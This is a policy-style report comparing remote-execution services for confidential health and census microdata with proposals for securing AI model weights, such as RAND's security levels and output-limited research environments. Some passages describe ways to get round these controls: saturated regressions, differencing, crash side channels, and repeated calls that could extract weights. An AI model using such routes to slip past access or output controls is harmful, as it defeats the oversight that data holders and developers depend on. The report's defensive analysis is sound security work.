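# Code-to-data remote execution in health and census research as a precedent for protecting model weights

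## Background on confidential data, remote execution and model weights

Remote execution lets researchers use confidential data without being given the data. The researcher submits a program, the organisation that holds the data runs it on its own computers, and only the results come back. Data archives have offered this service for more than twenty years, and OpenSAFELY, a newer platform, applies the same idea to patient records in England. AI developers now have a similar problem, because their own researchers need to examine trained models closely and those models would be worth a great deal to a thief. Whether these systems are a useful precedent depends on how records about people compare with the files of numbers that make up an AI model.

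### Microdata and the trouble with removing names

Microdata are records about individual people, households or firms. A file with one row for each nurse in a city is microdata, and the nurses' average income is an aggregate calculated from it. Researchers want the rows so they can study questions they cannot answer from published totals, such as whether income falls after an illness among people of the same age and occupation. Methods that keep statistics from revealing facts about individuals are called statistical disclosure control. The simplest step a data holder can take is to delete names, addresses and identity numbers, which is the main part of what people usually call de-identification.

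Deleting names works badly because the remaining columns, taken together, often describe only one person. The best-known case is that of William Weld, governor of Massachusetts in the 1990s, whose medical record the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney picked out using his ZIP code, date of birth and gender. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, went back to the case to ask how sure she could have been. Suppose that a randomly chosen person has Weld's combination of attributes with probability p, in a population of n people. The chance that he is the only one is

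(1 − p)^(n − 1)

since each of the other n − 1 people must fail to match. For Weld this came to 58%. Sweeney could also have been right by luck if others shared his attributes (with two others, she would have had one chance in three), and counting those cases her match had a 77% chance of being correct. Had the file included his number of children, which was five, the figure would have been 99.8%. By the same method, fifteen demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique.

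Releasing only a sample of records protects people much less than some specialists in disclosure control assume. They question what such matches prove because a released file is nearly always a sample, so the record that fits John Doe may belong to somebody else while Doe himself is not in the file. Rocher and colleagues tested this objection by fitting their statistical model to 1% samples and using it to predict which records were unique in the full population. On US census data, when the model estimated the probability of uniqueness at above 95%, it was wrong about 5% of the time. Even a small sample therefore holds enough information to show which matches are reliable.

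Re-identification is still uncommon. *A decade of research on genetic privacy*, a review of work at a Vanderbilt University centre, describes the risk in properly maintained genetic databases as "not significant" at present, though not trivial. That estimate depends heavily on the proper maintenance. In the review's example, an American research programme, the data holders had coarsened participants' locations and randomised dates before anyone computed the risk. Attacks are also getting easier to carry out. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and had it identify Hacker News users from their pseudonymous profiles, which would take a human investigator hours. They attacked free text, so the result applies only indirectly to medical tables, but anyone who wants to match a record first needs facts about the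 person, and such agents can gather them with little effort.

UK Biobank holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers. From 2012 it sent approved researchers the de-identified data they needed. Some of them later published their analysis code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and accidentally included participants' data. Biobank had to issue at least 80 takedown notices, according to Rocher and Morley's *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, and one of the files covered the hospital diagnoses of more than 400,000 people. In March 2026 the Guardian identified a participant from two easily known facts. Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, replied in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that the participant had volunteered those facts and that Biobank had no evidence that anyone had ever been identified against their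 will. He granted, however, that the possibility "can never be completely removed". By 2024 Biobank had already stopped sending out new files, with a few exceptions, and moved researchers onto a platform that it controls. But in April 2026, *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* recounts, de-identified participant data appeared for sale on overseas websites.

Data holders could obscure more detail in their files, but Bishop, Broeder and colleagues (2022), in *White Paper on Remote Access to Sensitive Data in the Social Sciences*, warn that de-identification can remove the information that makes the data useful. For example, a study of inequality needs the extreme incomes that make people recognisable. Audio, video and precise locations raise the same problem.

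### Four ways of giving access

Instead of releasing a less detailed file, a data holder can let researchers use the detailed one in a controlled setting. Four arrangements are common, and they differ mainly in what the researcher sees and what leaves the data holder's control.

| Arrangement | What the researcher sees | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Released file | Every record, usually with some detail removed | The file itself |
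| Secure room | The records, on a computer at the data holder's premises | Results that staff have checked |
| Remote access | The records, on a screen connected to the data holder's server | Pictures of the screen during the session; checked results afterwards |
| Remote execution | A description of the data, sometimes with invented records to practise on | Checked results of each submitted program |

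National statistical institutes began by giving researchers access to confidential data in secure rooms called research data centres. *Remote access issues*, a chapter of a handbook on statistical disclosure control, describes the ideal room as supervised, with computers that have no internet or email and block memory sticks. The main drawback is travel, which researchers complain about even in a country as small as the Netherlands. Remote access avoids this by letting researchers log in over an encrypted connection. The server sends only images of the desktop, so the data can't reach the researcher's own hard disk. But a researcher can still remember or photograph a record on the screen, so some data holders insist on a designated room without phones or cameras.

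Under remote execution, the researcher never sees a real record. The institute supplies a full description of the variables, and the researcher writes a script for an ordinary statistics package and submits it. Each submission and its run are together called a job. Before running the script, staff check it for commands that would expose individuals, such as a command to list cases or, less obviously, one that outputs the residuals of a regression. Residuals are the gaps between each person's actual value and the value the equation predicts, so anyone who has both the residuals and the predictions can add them to recover the original data. After the run, staff review the results for disclosure risk, which is known as output checking, and send back what passes.

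This is the strictest of the four arrangements and probably the most awkward to work with. A misplaced comma in a script can make the researcher wait a full turnaround to try again. Many institutes could reduce these delays by supplying dummy data, invented records with the same structure as the real ones, so that researchers can find errors before submitting a script. The work for staff is harder to reduce, because analysts try many models and keep one, and the institute has to check them all since it cannot know in advance which one that will be. Bishop and colleagues add that researchers who cannot browse the data have limited control over the analysis and over whether its output is correct, so the method suits studies in which they already know exactly what the data look like.

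All of the controlled settings use admission rules and contracts as well as technical barriers to protect data. The institutes admit researchers from selected institutions and require them to sign a contract. They prefer that the institution sign too, so that a whole university can lose access if one researcher breaks the terms.

### What a model consists of

A trained language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Given the text "The patient went home after three", the program splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies and adds them using its own share of the weights. The intermediate results are called activations. The program finally computes a score, called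 a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, including likely ones such as "days" and unlikely ones such as "spoons". A simple formula turns the logits into probabilities, which the program uses to pick the next token. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations and logits change.

Training is the process that sets the weights. They start out as random numbers, and the first predictions are useless. For each stretch of training text, the software compares the predicted probabilities with the token that really came next and expresses the error as a single number, the loss L. It then computes the gradient, which states for every weight w how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

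new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The gradient has one entry per weight, so a complete gradient is roughly as large as the model. Developers repeat the step over enormous quantities of text and save the weights from time to time. Each saved copy is a checkpoint.

A late checkpoint contains most of what the developer has paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated at the time that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of its layers, which may be deducible from the structure of the weights. When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can monitor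 them, refuse their requests, close their accounts or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machines, and that copy can be duplicated. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A stolen checkpoint, like a Biobank file on GitHub, cannot be recalled, but its new holder can use it without first matching it against other data.

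Checkpoints are easier to guard in another respect. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, which makes copying them slow and conspicuous, and a company can keep them on a small number of servers. In a later report, RAND contrasts them with algorithmic insights, the ideas behind better training methods, which are spread over code, documents and people's memories and can leak in a conversation.

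### Who gets to touch the weights

Laboratory staff have good reasons to want the weights file itself. Engineers resume training from a checkpoint, or fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of examples. Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at its outputs by recording its activations, altering some of them and observing how the logits change. Others compare early and late checkpoints to find out when a model acquired an ability or an unwanted behavior. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives users full access to the weights. Anyone with full access can copy them. Some weights have had even less protection. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI after RAND's report came out, mentions weights stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

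RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted its recommendations into five security levels, according to the attacker that a system should withstand:

- SL1 is enough to stop most amateurs.
- SL2 should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target in mind.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
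- SL4 should stop most of the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024; *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first version of detailed requirements for it.

The advice that most directly affects researchers begins at SL3, the first level that covers insiders. A company should cut the number of people with access, which also leaves an outside attacker fewer employees to impersonate. Nobody, however trusted, should be able to read the weights directly. RAND describes several hardened interfaces that could replace direct reading. The security team might approve a small set of functions, such as one that accepts inputs and returns the results of the model's final layer. The team would need to choose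 these carefully, since a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight could be run repeatedly to extract them all. Or researchers might run any code they like inside a secure environment whose total output stays below, say, 1% of the size of the weights per year. RAND's example is a server that takes in code and data through one connection and sends out results through another, at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. For the most flexible work, staff could use a computer with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

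RAND's proposed isolated network for model weights resembles a statistical institute's research data centre. Its output-limited environment is effectively remote execution, with a cap on output volume serving much of the purpose that output checkers serve for microdata. RAND proposes admitting at most 100 people to the output-limited environment and 50 to the isolated network, and allowing only 20 to copy the weights.

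The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how tightly to restrict access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They disagreed as sharply about output limits, which some considered an excellent safeguard and others both ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. RAND argues that better interfaces can ease the conflict considerably, because most uses of the weights do not require free access to the whole file. This judgement rests largely on interviews, and it is much less obvious that it holds for research than for serving customers. An epidemiologist can estimate a drug's effect across millions of patient records without holding, or even seeing, any of them, but it is unclear whether a researcher can study a checkpoint in the same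 way, without holding it.

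## LISSY and the job submission systems that followed it

The Luxembourg Income Study, now called LIS, runs the oldest remote execution service for household surveys, using software called LISSY. The economist Timothy Smeeding, the sociologist Lee Rainwater and the psychologist Gaston Schaber founded the study in 1983. Gornick, Ragnarsdottir and Kostecki, in *Cross-National Data Center in Luxembourg, LIS*, trace its origin to a shortage of dependable microdata for comparing poverty and inequality between countries. LIS staff convert each national survey into a common set of variables, so that a researcher can run the same program on data from Norway and Mexico.

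### One archive under many laws

The founders of LIS had to persuade governments to hand over their surveys. Smeeding, Jesuit and Alkemade (2002), in *The LIS/LES Project Databank*, recall that in the early 1980s only a handful of countries let university researchers use household income microdata. Japan, Sweden and Finland wanted to protect the people surveyed, while Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom sold their data and had a financial reason to prevent free copies from circulating. The project settled in Luxembourg largely because the country had the strictest data protection laws in the OECD, and LIS promised contributors that it would not distribute their data abroad. According to Coder (2000), in *User Services and Data Management in the Luxembourg Income Study*, many contributors made it a formal condition that nobody redistribute or copy the files.

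Researchers would then have had to travel to Luxembourg for every analysis, which few would have done regularly. Remote execution removed the need to travel, and one arrangement could satisfy countries with quite different laws. Some governments still capped the highest incomes or deleted geographic detail before LIS opened their data to users. Others refused to let their labour force surveys, which had larger samples and more detail, leave the country under any arrangement. A sister project on employment therefore had data from only 16 countries when the income study had 26.

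Users first sent their programs on diskettes and, from 1987, by e-mail over an academic network, according to Rowland's *An Examination of Monitored, Remote Microdata Access Systems* (2003). The network reached about 588 universities, according to Rainwater and Smeeding's *The Luxembourg Income Study* (1988). A later web interface originally required a Java application but now runs in an ordinary browser. LISSY 10.0, which LIS announced in November 2025, lets users stop a job when they notice a mistake. By 2002 users were pressing for files they could download, and Smeeding and his co-authors admitted that a system once considered revolutionary looked "backward" by some standards, but most countries' terms did not allow looser access. Users still cannot download any of the 1,060 income datasets from 54 countries that LIS now lists in *Our Data*.

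### A job from start to finish

A researcher registers for one year at a time and writes a program in R, SAS, SPSS or Stata, the usual statistics packages. Since she has no file to open, she refers to each dataset by an alias. In the scheme that LIS's *Job Submission* sets out, lu10p stands for Luxembourg (lu), 2010 (10) and the file of persons (p), and lu10h is the matching file of households. A complete Stata program can be as short as this:

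```
use $lu10p, clear
regress pi11 edyrs
```

The first line loads the data, and LISSY replaces the alias with the file's real location. The second estimates how wages (pi11) rise with years of education (edyrs). The researcher can test the program at home on sample files, which are too artificial to support any conclusion but will expose typing errors.

After she submits the job, LISSY verifies her identity and scans the program for forbidden commands and forbidden sequences of commands or variables. If it finds none, it runs the program, checks the size and content of the output, and then emails a plain-text listing to her registered address. For the program above, the listing would contain the estimated coefficients, their standard errors and the number of people in the analysis. LIS says this usually takes a couple of minutes.

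Suppose she adds two lines:

```
predict gap, residuals
list gap in 1/20
```

Using "list" to print the residuals of the first twenty people could reveal their wages. If a job contains that word, LISSY stops it, moves it to a secure area, sends the message "set for review", and leaves it for a member of staff. The forbidden commands published by LIS include "print" in SAS and SPSS and "list" and "type" in Stata, which can display raw contents. Stata users must also avoid "dir", "ls", "cd" and "pwd", which would let them look around the server, and "erase" and "rm", which delete files.

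Some forbidden output comes from normally harmless commands. A frequency table of marital status is fine, but one of wages has a separate row for almost every person, so it amounts to a list of records. LISSY treats such tables as suspicious too. It also holds back very long listings, and excessive length is the most common reason for holding one back. Length is a crude but sensible test, because averages and regression results take up much less space than the records behind them.

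### What the filters miss

Filters of this kind are good at catching the obvious ways to print a record, including those a careless researcher might use by accident, but they are much weaker against permitted commands that produce the same information. Statisticians have pointed out the danger of saturated models, which are regressions with a separate term for every combination of characteristics. If a program regresses wages on every combination of occupation, town and age, the predicted wage for each combination is the average wage of the people in it. If only one nurse of a certain age works in a town, the predicted wage for that combination is her actual wage. The program contains no forbidden word, and its output looks like any other regression table.

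A filter can catch this only if it has a count of the people each number is based on. ANDRE, an e-mail system that the US National Center for Health Statistics opened in 1998, deletes every line of output with too few cases. But regression tables rarely show a count for each coefficient. Germany's official statistics offices deal with this by requiring researchers to supply the number of cases underlying every result, under rules reproduced in *Remote access issues*.

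The restrictions also depend on the programming language. LIS publishes forbidden commands for SAS, SPSS and Stata but none for R, where typing an object's name normally displays it. For R, LIS has instead changed the syntax that produces output.

A harder problem is differencing, in which two results that are each safe can reveal a record when someone subtracts one from the other. The German rules address the simplest case. A researcher who reports results for a whole population and for one subgroup must also report the remainder, so that a checker can see whether it is too small. This works only when the checker knows the results are related.

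Schouten and Cigrang (2003), in *Remote Access Systems for Statistical Analysis of Microdata*, used LISSY to examine what such systems can do in general. They use "remote access" to mean what this report calls remote execution. The advantage they describe is that the agency keeps control of its data and users do not have to keep visiting the agency. Software can also check each program and each output by fixed rules, but the agency cannot realistically check every output against all the others. According to Rowland, they reasoned that a full check of queries in combination might be too complicated or too slow, or might restrict users too heavily.

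LISSY's usage shows the scale of the difficulty. Rowland reports that between January 2001 and June 2003, 213 users submitted an average of 36,280 programs a year, or about 170 each. One typical user's jobs from a single year form more than 14,000 pairs, not counting groups of three or combinations with colleagues' jobs or tables that governments have already published. None of the nine systems Rowland reviewed in Europe, North America and Australia had an automatic defence against such combinations, though some, including LISSY, logged users' requests. A year earlier, Smeeding and colleagues had recommended the LIS model to other agencies as carrying "no risk of violating the confidentiality and privacy of survey respondents". That claim was too strong, because LISSY keeps the files in Luxembourg but does not guarantee that every fact in them stays secret.

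Filters can also block too much. The US Census Bureau tested Advanced Query, a web system that built tables from census records on request, with 82 outside and internal users. They evaluated about 370 tables, and apparently only a little over half fully met their needs. The others fell short mainly because of the confidentiality filters, which often removed the small areas that users had asked about.

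### The cost of checking every run

Most of those 36,280 programs a year never led to a publication. LIS issued a little over 45 working papers in 2002, or one for roughly every 800 programs. The true ratio is somewhat lower because some research appeared elsewhere, but the figure gives an idea of how many discarded runs an agency has to check for each one that ends up in a paper.

LISSY can do this because software does nearly all of the checking. The delays are longer when people do it. At about the same time, Statistics Canada's staff took one or two working days to return results for a health survey that drew between 40 and 100 programs a month. *A Modern Job Submission Application to Access IAB's Confidential Administrative and Survey Research Data* (Eberle, Müller and Heining, 2016) reports that staff at Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) needed an average of 16 minutes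 to check a job, and as long as three hours for some. At that average, checking LISSY's jobs by hand would have taken about 9,700 hours a year, the full-time work of five or six people.

The systems that followed LISSY divide this work between software and staff in different ways.

| System | Check on the program | Check on the results |
|---|---|---|
| LISSY | Software; staff see suspicious jobs | Software; staff see long or suspicious listings |
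| ANDRE (US health statistics) | Software deletes or rewrites certain commands | Software removes extreme values and small groups; staff settle doubtful cases |
| RADL (Australia) | Software disables certain commands | Staff, with automatic triggers to direct their attention |
| BIRD (Bank of Italy) | Keyword blacklist and greylist; staff read long or complex programs | Staff examine every output |
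| JoSuA (IAB, Germany) | Staff approve any extra command libraries | Software for results that users may only view; staff for results they may download |

**JoSuA.** The IAB holds day-by-day employment histories of people in Germany from 1975 onwards. Until 2015 researchers e-mailed their programs, and staff copied them by hand into an isolated network. JoSuA, short for Job Submission Application, automated this. Researchers need most results only to decide what to try next, so JoSuA lets them choose between two modes for each job. In "Presentation / Publication" mode, staff check the output and the researcher can download it. In "Internal Use" mode, a script removes risky patterns of text from the output, and the researcher sees what remains as images in a browser. She cannot download the images, and a watermark reminds her that she has agreed not to photograph them. She loses access to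 the images once she submits a job for publication.

By 2016 users were submitting about 700 jobs a month, 85% of them for internal use, compared with 1,800 in the whole of 2014. Staff spent 90 hours on checking in the first quarter of 2016, down from 120 a year earlier. Checking every job at 16 minutes each would have taken about 560 hours. Eberle and colleagues concede that no filtering script catches everything and that the contract has to cover the remaining risk. The IAB's *How to use JoSuA* warns that sending an unapproved result to anyone, even to the institute's own staff with a question about it, is a breach of the contract.

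JoSuA also limits the number of jobs and the size of their results. Each project may submit nine internal jobs a day and eight publication jobs a month. IAB's *JoSuA manual* caps the results of one job at 8 megabytes, so a project can download at most 64 megabytes a month. RAND's proposed limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for an environment holding model weights would allow more than four times as much. The IAB's limits probably exist mainly to spare its staff and servers, but they show that researchers can do serious empirical work under a tight output cap, at least when the output is statistics. Extra command libraries need staff approval and must be plain text, so users cannot upload compiled code, which a reviewer could not read.

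**BIRD**, the Bank of Italy's system for remote execution on its surveys of firms, relies more heavily on people. Software looks for words on a blacklist and a greylist, and an employee examines the output of every program that runs. As of 2019 the blacklist was very short. The bank reasoned that a short list gives researchers more freedom but leaves staff more to check, and that it could lengthen the list if the number of jobs grew faster than the staff. The bank also removes identifying variables and censors extreme values before any program runs, so an error by the checker would expose less.

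The Australian Bureau of Statistics took this approach further with its Remote Access Data Laboratory (RADL), which opened in 2003. Programs ran on files in which the bureau had already reduced the detail and altered a small number of values. With that protection in place, the bureau at first let users download up to 30 individual records to investigate outliers, which LISSY's operators have never been free to allow.

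The bureau then developed a much more restrictive system, DataAnalyser, in which users choose analyses from menus instead of writing code. O'Keefe, Gould and Churches (2014), in *Comparison of Two Remote Access Systems Recently Developed and Implemented in Australia*, list its safeguards. DataAnalyser drops a few randomly chosen records before a regression, which makes it harder to learn anything by subtracting one run's results from another's. It refuses a model with too few records for each estimated parameter, or one in which any record has too much leverage, meaning influence over its own predicted value. These rules stop the saturated regression described above. A person's leverage in that model is one divided by the number of people who share her combination of characteristics, so the lone nurse has a leverage of 1, the highest possible.

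DataAnalyser can apply such precise rules because its designers know every analysis that a user can request. A filter for code that users write themselves has to rely on guesses about what the code will do. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) argues that a well-chosen set of commands can cover much of the ordinary analysis users need, leaving unrestricted coding to a very small group of experts. RAND's suggestion that a security team approve a few functions for working with model weights follows the same reasoning. This approach would suit AI researchers to the extent that they repeat the same few operations on different inputs, but it would work badly when they need an operation that nobody has approved yet.

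## Census research data centres and synthetic data with validation

LISSY and its successors keep researchers away from the records and restrict what they can run. The US Census Bureau's main service for outside researchers instead admits them to a guarded room, where they can browse confidential microdata and write and run their own code without such restrictions. To protect the data, the Bureau relies on first giving them a legal status close to that of its own employees. Since about 2007 it has also offered a service in which researchers write code on artificial records and staff rerun it on the real ones.

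### Sworn researchers in a guarded room

The Census Bureau (2015) dates its network of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers to 1994. In the early 2000s it had seven of these centers outside its own offices. There were 20 by 2015, and the Bureau now lists 40, with more than 50 partner organisations such as universities.

Title 13 of the US Code forbids anyone to disclose what people and firms have told the Census Bureau, but it makes research access possible by allowing the Bureau to swear in outsiders as temporary staff to assist with its work. According to the Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026), a researcher with this Special Sworn Status faces the same penalties as a regular employee, which are a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The duty of confidentiality lasts for life. Because the law covers only people who help the Bureau, the research project must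 also benefit the Bureau's own data programmes, and the researcher must write a technical report describing those benefits.

A researcher applies through a portal that 16 federal statistical agencies share, preferably after consulting the administrator of her local centre. She must have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years. She must also pass a background investigation and give her fingerprints, according to the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*.

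NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives review times for the portal. In 2025, agencies took an average of 53 days to review a request for one agency's data, and 129 days when several agencies had to agree. These averages cover all 16 agencies and exclude the time researchers spend drafting proposals. Researchers submitted 317 applications that year, although four agencies, including the statistics division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had paused or postponed part of the process. The number of active projects is less certain, because the Census Bureau's total of more than 600 projects using its data combines current projects with completed ones and appears to be several years old.

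Inside the room, the researcher works at a thin client, a computer without a hard drive that connects her to servers in Bowie, Maryland. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources* lists other precautions, including badge readers, security cameras and logs of everything users do. The usual bans on the internet and memory sticks apply, so staff upload any outside code or data she wants to use. She may not open the door for cleaners, security guards or colleagues who have forgotten their badges.

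The researcher can keep her phone with her and listen to downloaded music, so long as she makes no calls and stays offline. The Bureau relies on its cameras, her oath and the threat of prison to stop her photographing the screen.

The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) require output checking for notes, programs and written summaries as well as statistics. Without clearance, a researcher may not tell a teammate outside the centre even whether a coefficient was positive. The Bureau also refuses to release results that fall outside the approved project, even if they are harmless.

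Some researchers can now do the same work at home on their own computers. The Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* requires every dataset in the project to be eligible, and several agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, do not take part. New researchers must start in a centre. Those working at home use a single approved workspace, which an administrator inspects by video at least once a year, and they may not have a phone in it.

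### Writing code on people who do not exist

The second service began because getting into a data centre took so long. Vilhuber (2024) describes in *Using containers for analysis validation at scale* how he and others set up a server at Cornell University where economists could start work on synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones. The server's two main files were the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which imitates a household survey linked to tax and Social Security records, and the Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database, which imitates the employment and payroll histories of American business establishments.

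To make such a file, statisticians fit models to the confidential records and replace the real values with random draws from the models. In a simplified case with three variables, they would use the identity

f(age, schooling, earnings) = f(age) × f(schooling | age) × f(earnings | age, schooling)

where f stands for a probability distribution and the bar means "given". The software draws an age, then a level of schooling that is plausible at that age, then earnings that are plausible given both. The resulting person does not exist. But the link between schooling and earnings survives in the file, provided that the statisticians' model of earnings described it correctly.

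A researcher logged in to the Cornell server, developed her program on the synthetic file and told the Bureau when it was ready. In a step the Bureau called validation, staff copied the program to a secure system, ran it on the confidential data, checked the output and sent her what they could release. This arrangement is remote execution with unusually realistic dummy data. The designers originally hoped the synthetic data would be realistic enough to make most validations unnecessary.

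### How closely the synthetic results matched

One way to test this hope is to compare confidence intervals, the ranges that express the uncertainty of an estimate. Let the real data give an interval from L to U and the synthetic data one from L* to U*, and let W be the length of the stretch that they share. Vilhuber and Abowd (2015), in *Usage and outcomes of the Synthetic Data Server*, used the measure

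J = ½ × [W / (U − L) + W / (U* − L*)]

which is 1 when the intervals coincide. If the real interval runs from 2 to 4 and the synthetic one from 3 to 7, they share a length of 1, and J is ½ × (1/2 + 1/4), or about 0.38. Across six validation requests that Vilhuber later tabulated, the average J for a request ranged from 0.10 to 0.87. Four of the six used the business file, and they included both the best match and the worst, so a user could not infer from one good result that the file would suit her next question.

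Stanley and Totty have since tested the household file more thoroughly in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, running the same analyses on the synthetic and confidential versions. The median error was 8% for descriptive statistics such as means and medians. For regressions and other models it was 24%, or 12% without one study of disability insurance that the synthetic data reproduced especially poorly. They also compared 94 model estimates by sign and statistical significance. The synthetic data led to the same conclusion as the real data for 63%, missed a real relationship for 33%, and showed a false relationship or reversed a true one for the remaining 4%.

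Stanley and Totty, who work at the Census Bureau and had helped to run validations, conclude that the file performs "quite well". That seems fair for averages but too favourable for regressions. A synthetic 95% confidence interval contained the estimate from the real data only 35% of the time, even though the synthetic intervals were about twice as wide as the real ones. Some of the failures were predictable, such as when Stanley and Totty merged in outside data. The synthetic results were then almost unrelated to the real ones, because the models used to create the file did not include those variables.

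The economist Marianne Bertrand and two co-authors found a less predictable failure while studying couples' incomes. In several datasets, the distribution of couples breaks sharply at the point where the wife earns more than half of their joint income. The synthetic file had no such break, probably because its models had smoothed it away. When the researchers requested validation, the break appeared in the confidential data, and they published it as their main finding.

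Most users seem to have understood the danger, since Vilhuber reports that almost none of the published articles used the synthetic results. He concludes that the files failed as a replacement for confidential data but were good enough for developing code, which is all that OpenSAFELY later used its much cruder dummy data for.

### What validation cost

Few users requested validation. By August 2015, 5 of 79 projects on the business file had done so. The server had 186 accounts by the end of that year and about 300 registered users by the time it closed. In 60% of the validation requests, researchers asked for more output than the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board would allow, apparently without realising that every validated number counted as a release of confidential results.

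Some users worked on the server mainly to prepare for a data centre. Of the first 106 users, nine had since obtained data centre access or were awaiting approval. The six still waiting in 2014 had started on the synthetic data an average of 516 days earlier, though some may have applied for access well after starting.

Validation was free for researchers. The National Science Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for the server, and in its last years the money came from the endowed chair of John Abowd, a Cornell economist, which was a fragile basis for a national service. The Bureau mainly contributed the labour of its staff, who vetted each program, ran it and reviewed the output by hand. The programs often broke, sometimes because they needed software that the secure system lacked, and sometimes because the researcher had typed in an intermediate result, such as an income cut-off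 calculated from the synthetic data, instead of having the program recalculate it. Staff then had to debug the code or send it back. At first a validation took a few weeks, while getting into a data centre took many months, but new disclosure rules later made validation much slower.

The Cornell server closed on 30 September 2022, but validation continues for the household file. The Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* describes the procedure in place since July 2024. Researchers download the synthetic files and test their programs on their own machines. Bureau staff then run the programs that work, and can return simple results in as little as seven business days. The Bureau accepts only SAS and Stata programs and limits how much output it will validate for each project.

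A June 2026 order from the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent, may threaten even this reduced service. According to The Census Project's *June 2026 Census Project Update* (2026), the order allows the Bureau to protect its statistics only by making figures coarser, for example by rounding them, or by withholding them. Synthetic records use neither method, so the Bureau may be unable to release new ones, and the order's effect on the existing files is unclear. The order also rules out random noise, which the Bureau added to its 2020 census tables after its own staff reconstructed individual records from the published 2010 tables.

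Vilhuber's remedy for broken programs is the container, a single file that packages a program with all the software it needs, so that the program runs the same way on any computer. A researcher could then prove that her program works before staff handle it. Most economists would have to start using containers, which appeared in only 0.13% of some 8,000 published packages of economics code. Staff would still have to review the output, and Vilhuber considers this review the most serious bottleneck.

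### Automatic release for tax data

The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has been working with the IRS to automate that review. *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (Barrientos, Williams and colleagues, 2021) investigated a server that would answer queries under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what the server releases. *Safe Data Technologies Validation Server Prototype* (Mendonca, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes the working prototype that followed in early 2024. A researcher writes a program in R using synthetic tax records and submits it. The server runs it on the confidential records, adds random noise to the results and returns them without any staff member looking at them.

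In the standard version of differential privacy, the typical size of the noise is

S / ε

where S is the most that one person's record could change the result and ε is the amount the researcher chooses to spend from a fixed privacy budget. Suppose that removing any one taxpayer could move an average income by at most $50. If she spends 1 unit, the noise will be around $50, and if she spends a tenth of a unit, it will be around $500. The prototype has separate budgets for results she only wants to look at while refining her analysis and for those she intends to publish. This resembles JoSuA's two modes, with a budget in place of the human checker.

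The budget also protects against differencing, which LISSY's filters could not stop. If a researcher requests an average with and without one taxpayer, the noise in each answer is about as large as the difference she is looking for. She could repeat the request many times and average the noise away, but each repetition uses up more of her budget. The protection is weaker than in standard differential privacy because the prototype estimates S from the data at hand instead of assuming the worst possible case. Burman (2024) describes this method as a relaxation. Colleagues could also pool their answers if each researcher has her own budget.

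Error messages are a less obvious way to leak data. A researcher could write a program that crashes only if a particular taxpayer earned more than $1 million, and learn the answer from whether it crashed. But researchers also need error messages to fix honest mistakes. Mendonca and colleagues had not settled how much these messages should reveal, and they were still working out how to add the right amount of noise to complex statistics. Their prototype ran on public data in place of tax records. Burman describes an internal version that could compute counts, means, variances and some common regressions, which is far less than a sworn researcher can do in a data centre.

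### Trusting the person or the boundary

The Bureau's two services rely on different checks. For a data centre, the Bureau investigates the researcher before she starts, then lets her see real records. She could memorise a neighbour's income and repeat it years later, a crime the Bureau might never detect. An applicant for the synthetic data will never touch the confidential data, so she needs no such investigation. Staff ask only whether the file contains what the project needs, and they approve most applications within five business days. Confidentiality then depends on how well staff check her program and its output. The planned tax server would have software do that checking, although the Tax Policy Center's *Dear Senators Crapo And Grassley* says that IRS staff would still choose who can use it.

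The stronger boundary prevents researchers from browsing the real data, as any form of remote execution does. Stanley and Totty see this as an advantage because a researcher with few validations cannot easily try one analysis after another until something looks significant. But studying an unfamiliar model takes a lot of exploration, so many AI researchers would probably prefer the secure room of a research data centre.

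The room also suits model weights better than census records in one respect, because a researcher can remember someone's income but not a model's weights. If a screen shows 5,000 numbers at a time, she would need 200 million photographs to copy a model with a trillion weights. She could still leave with an idea about how the model works, and cameras and badge readers would not prevent that.

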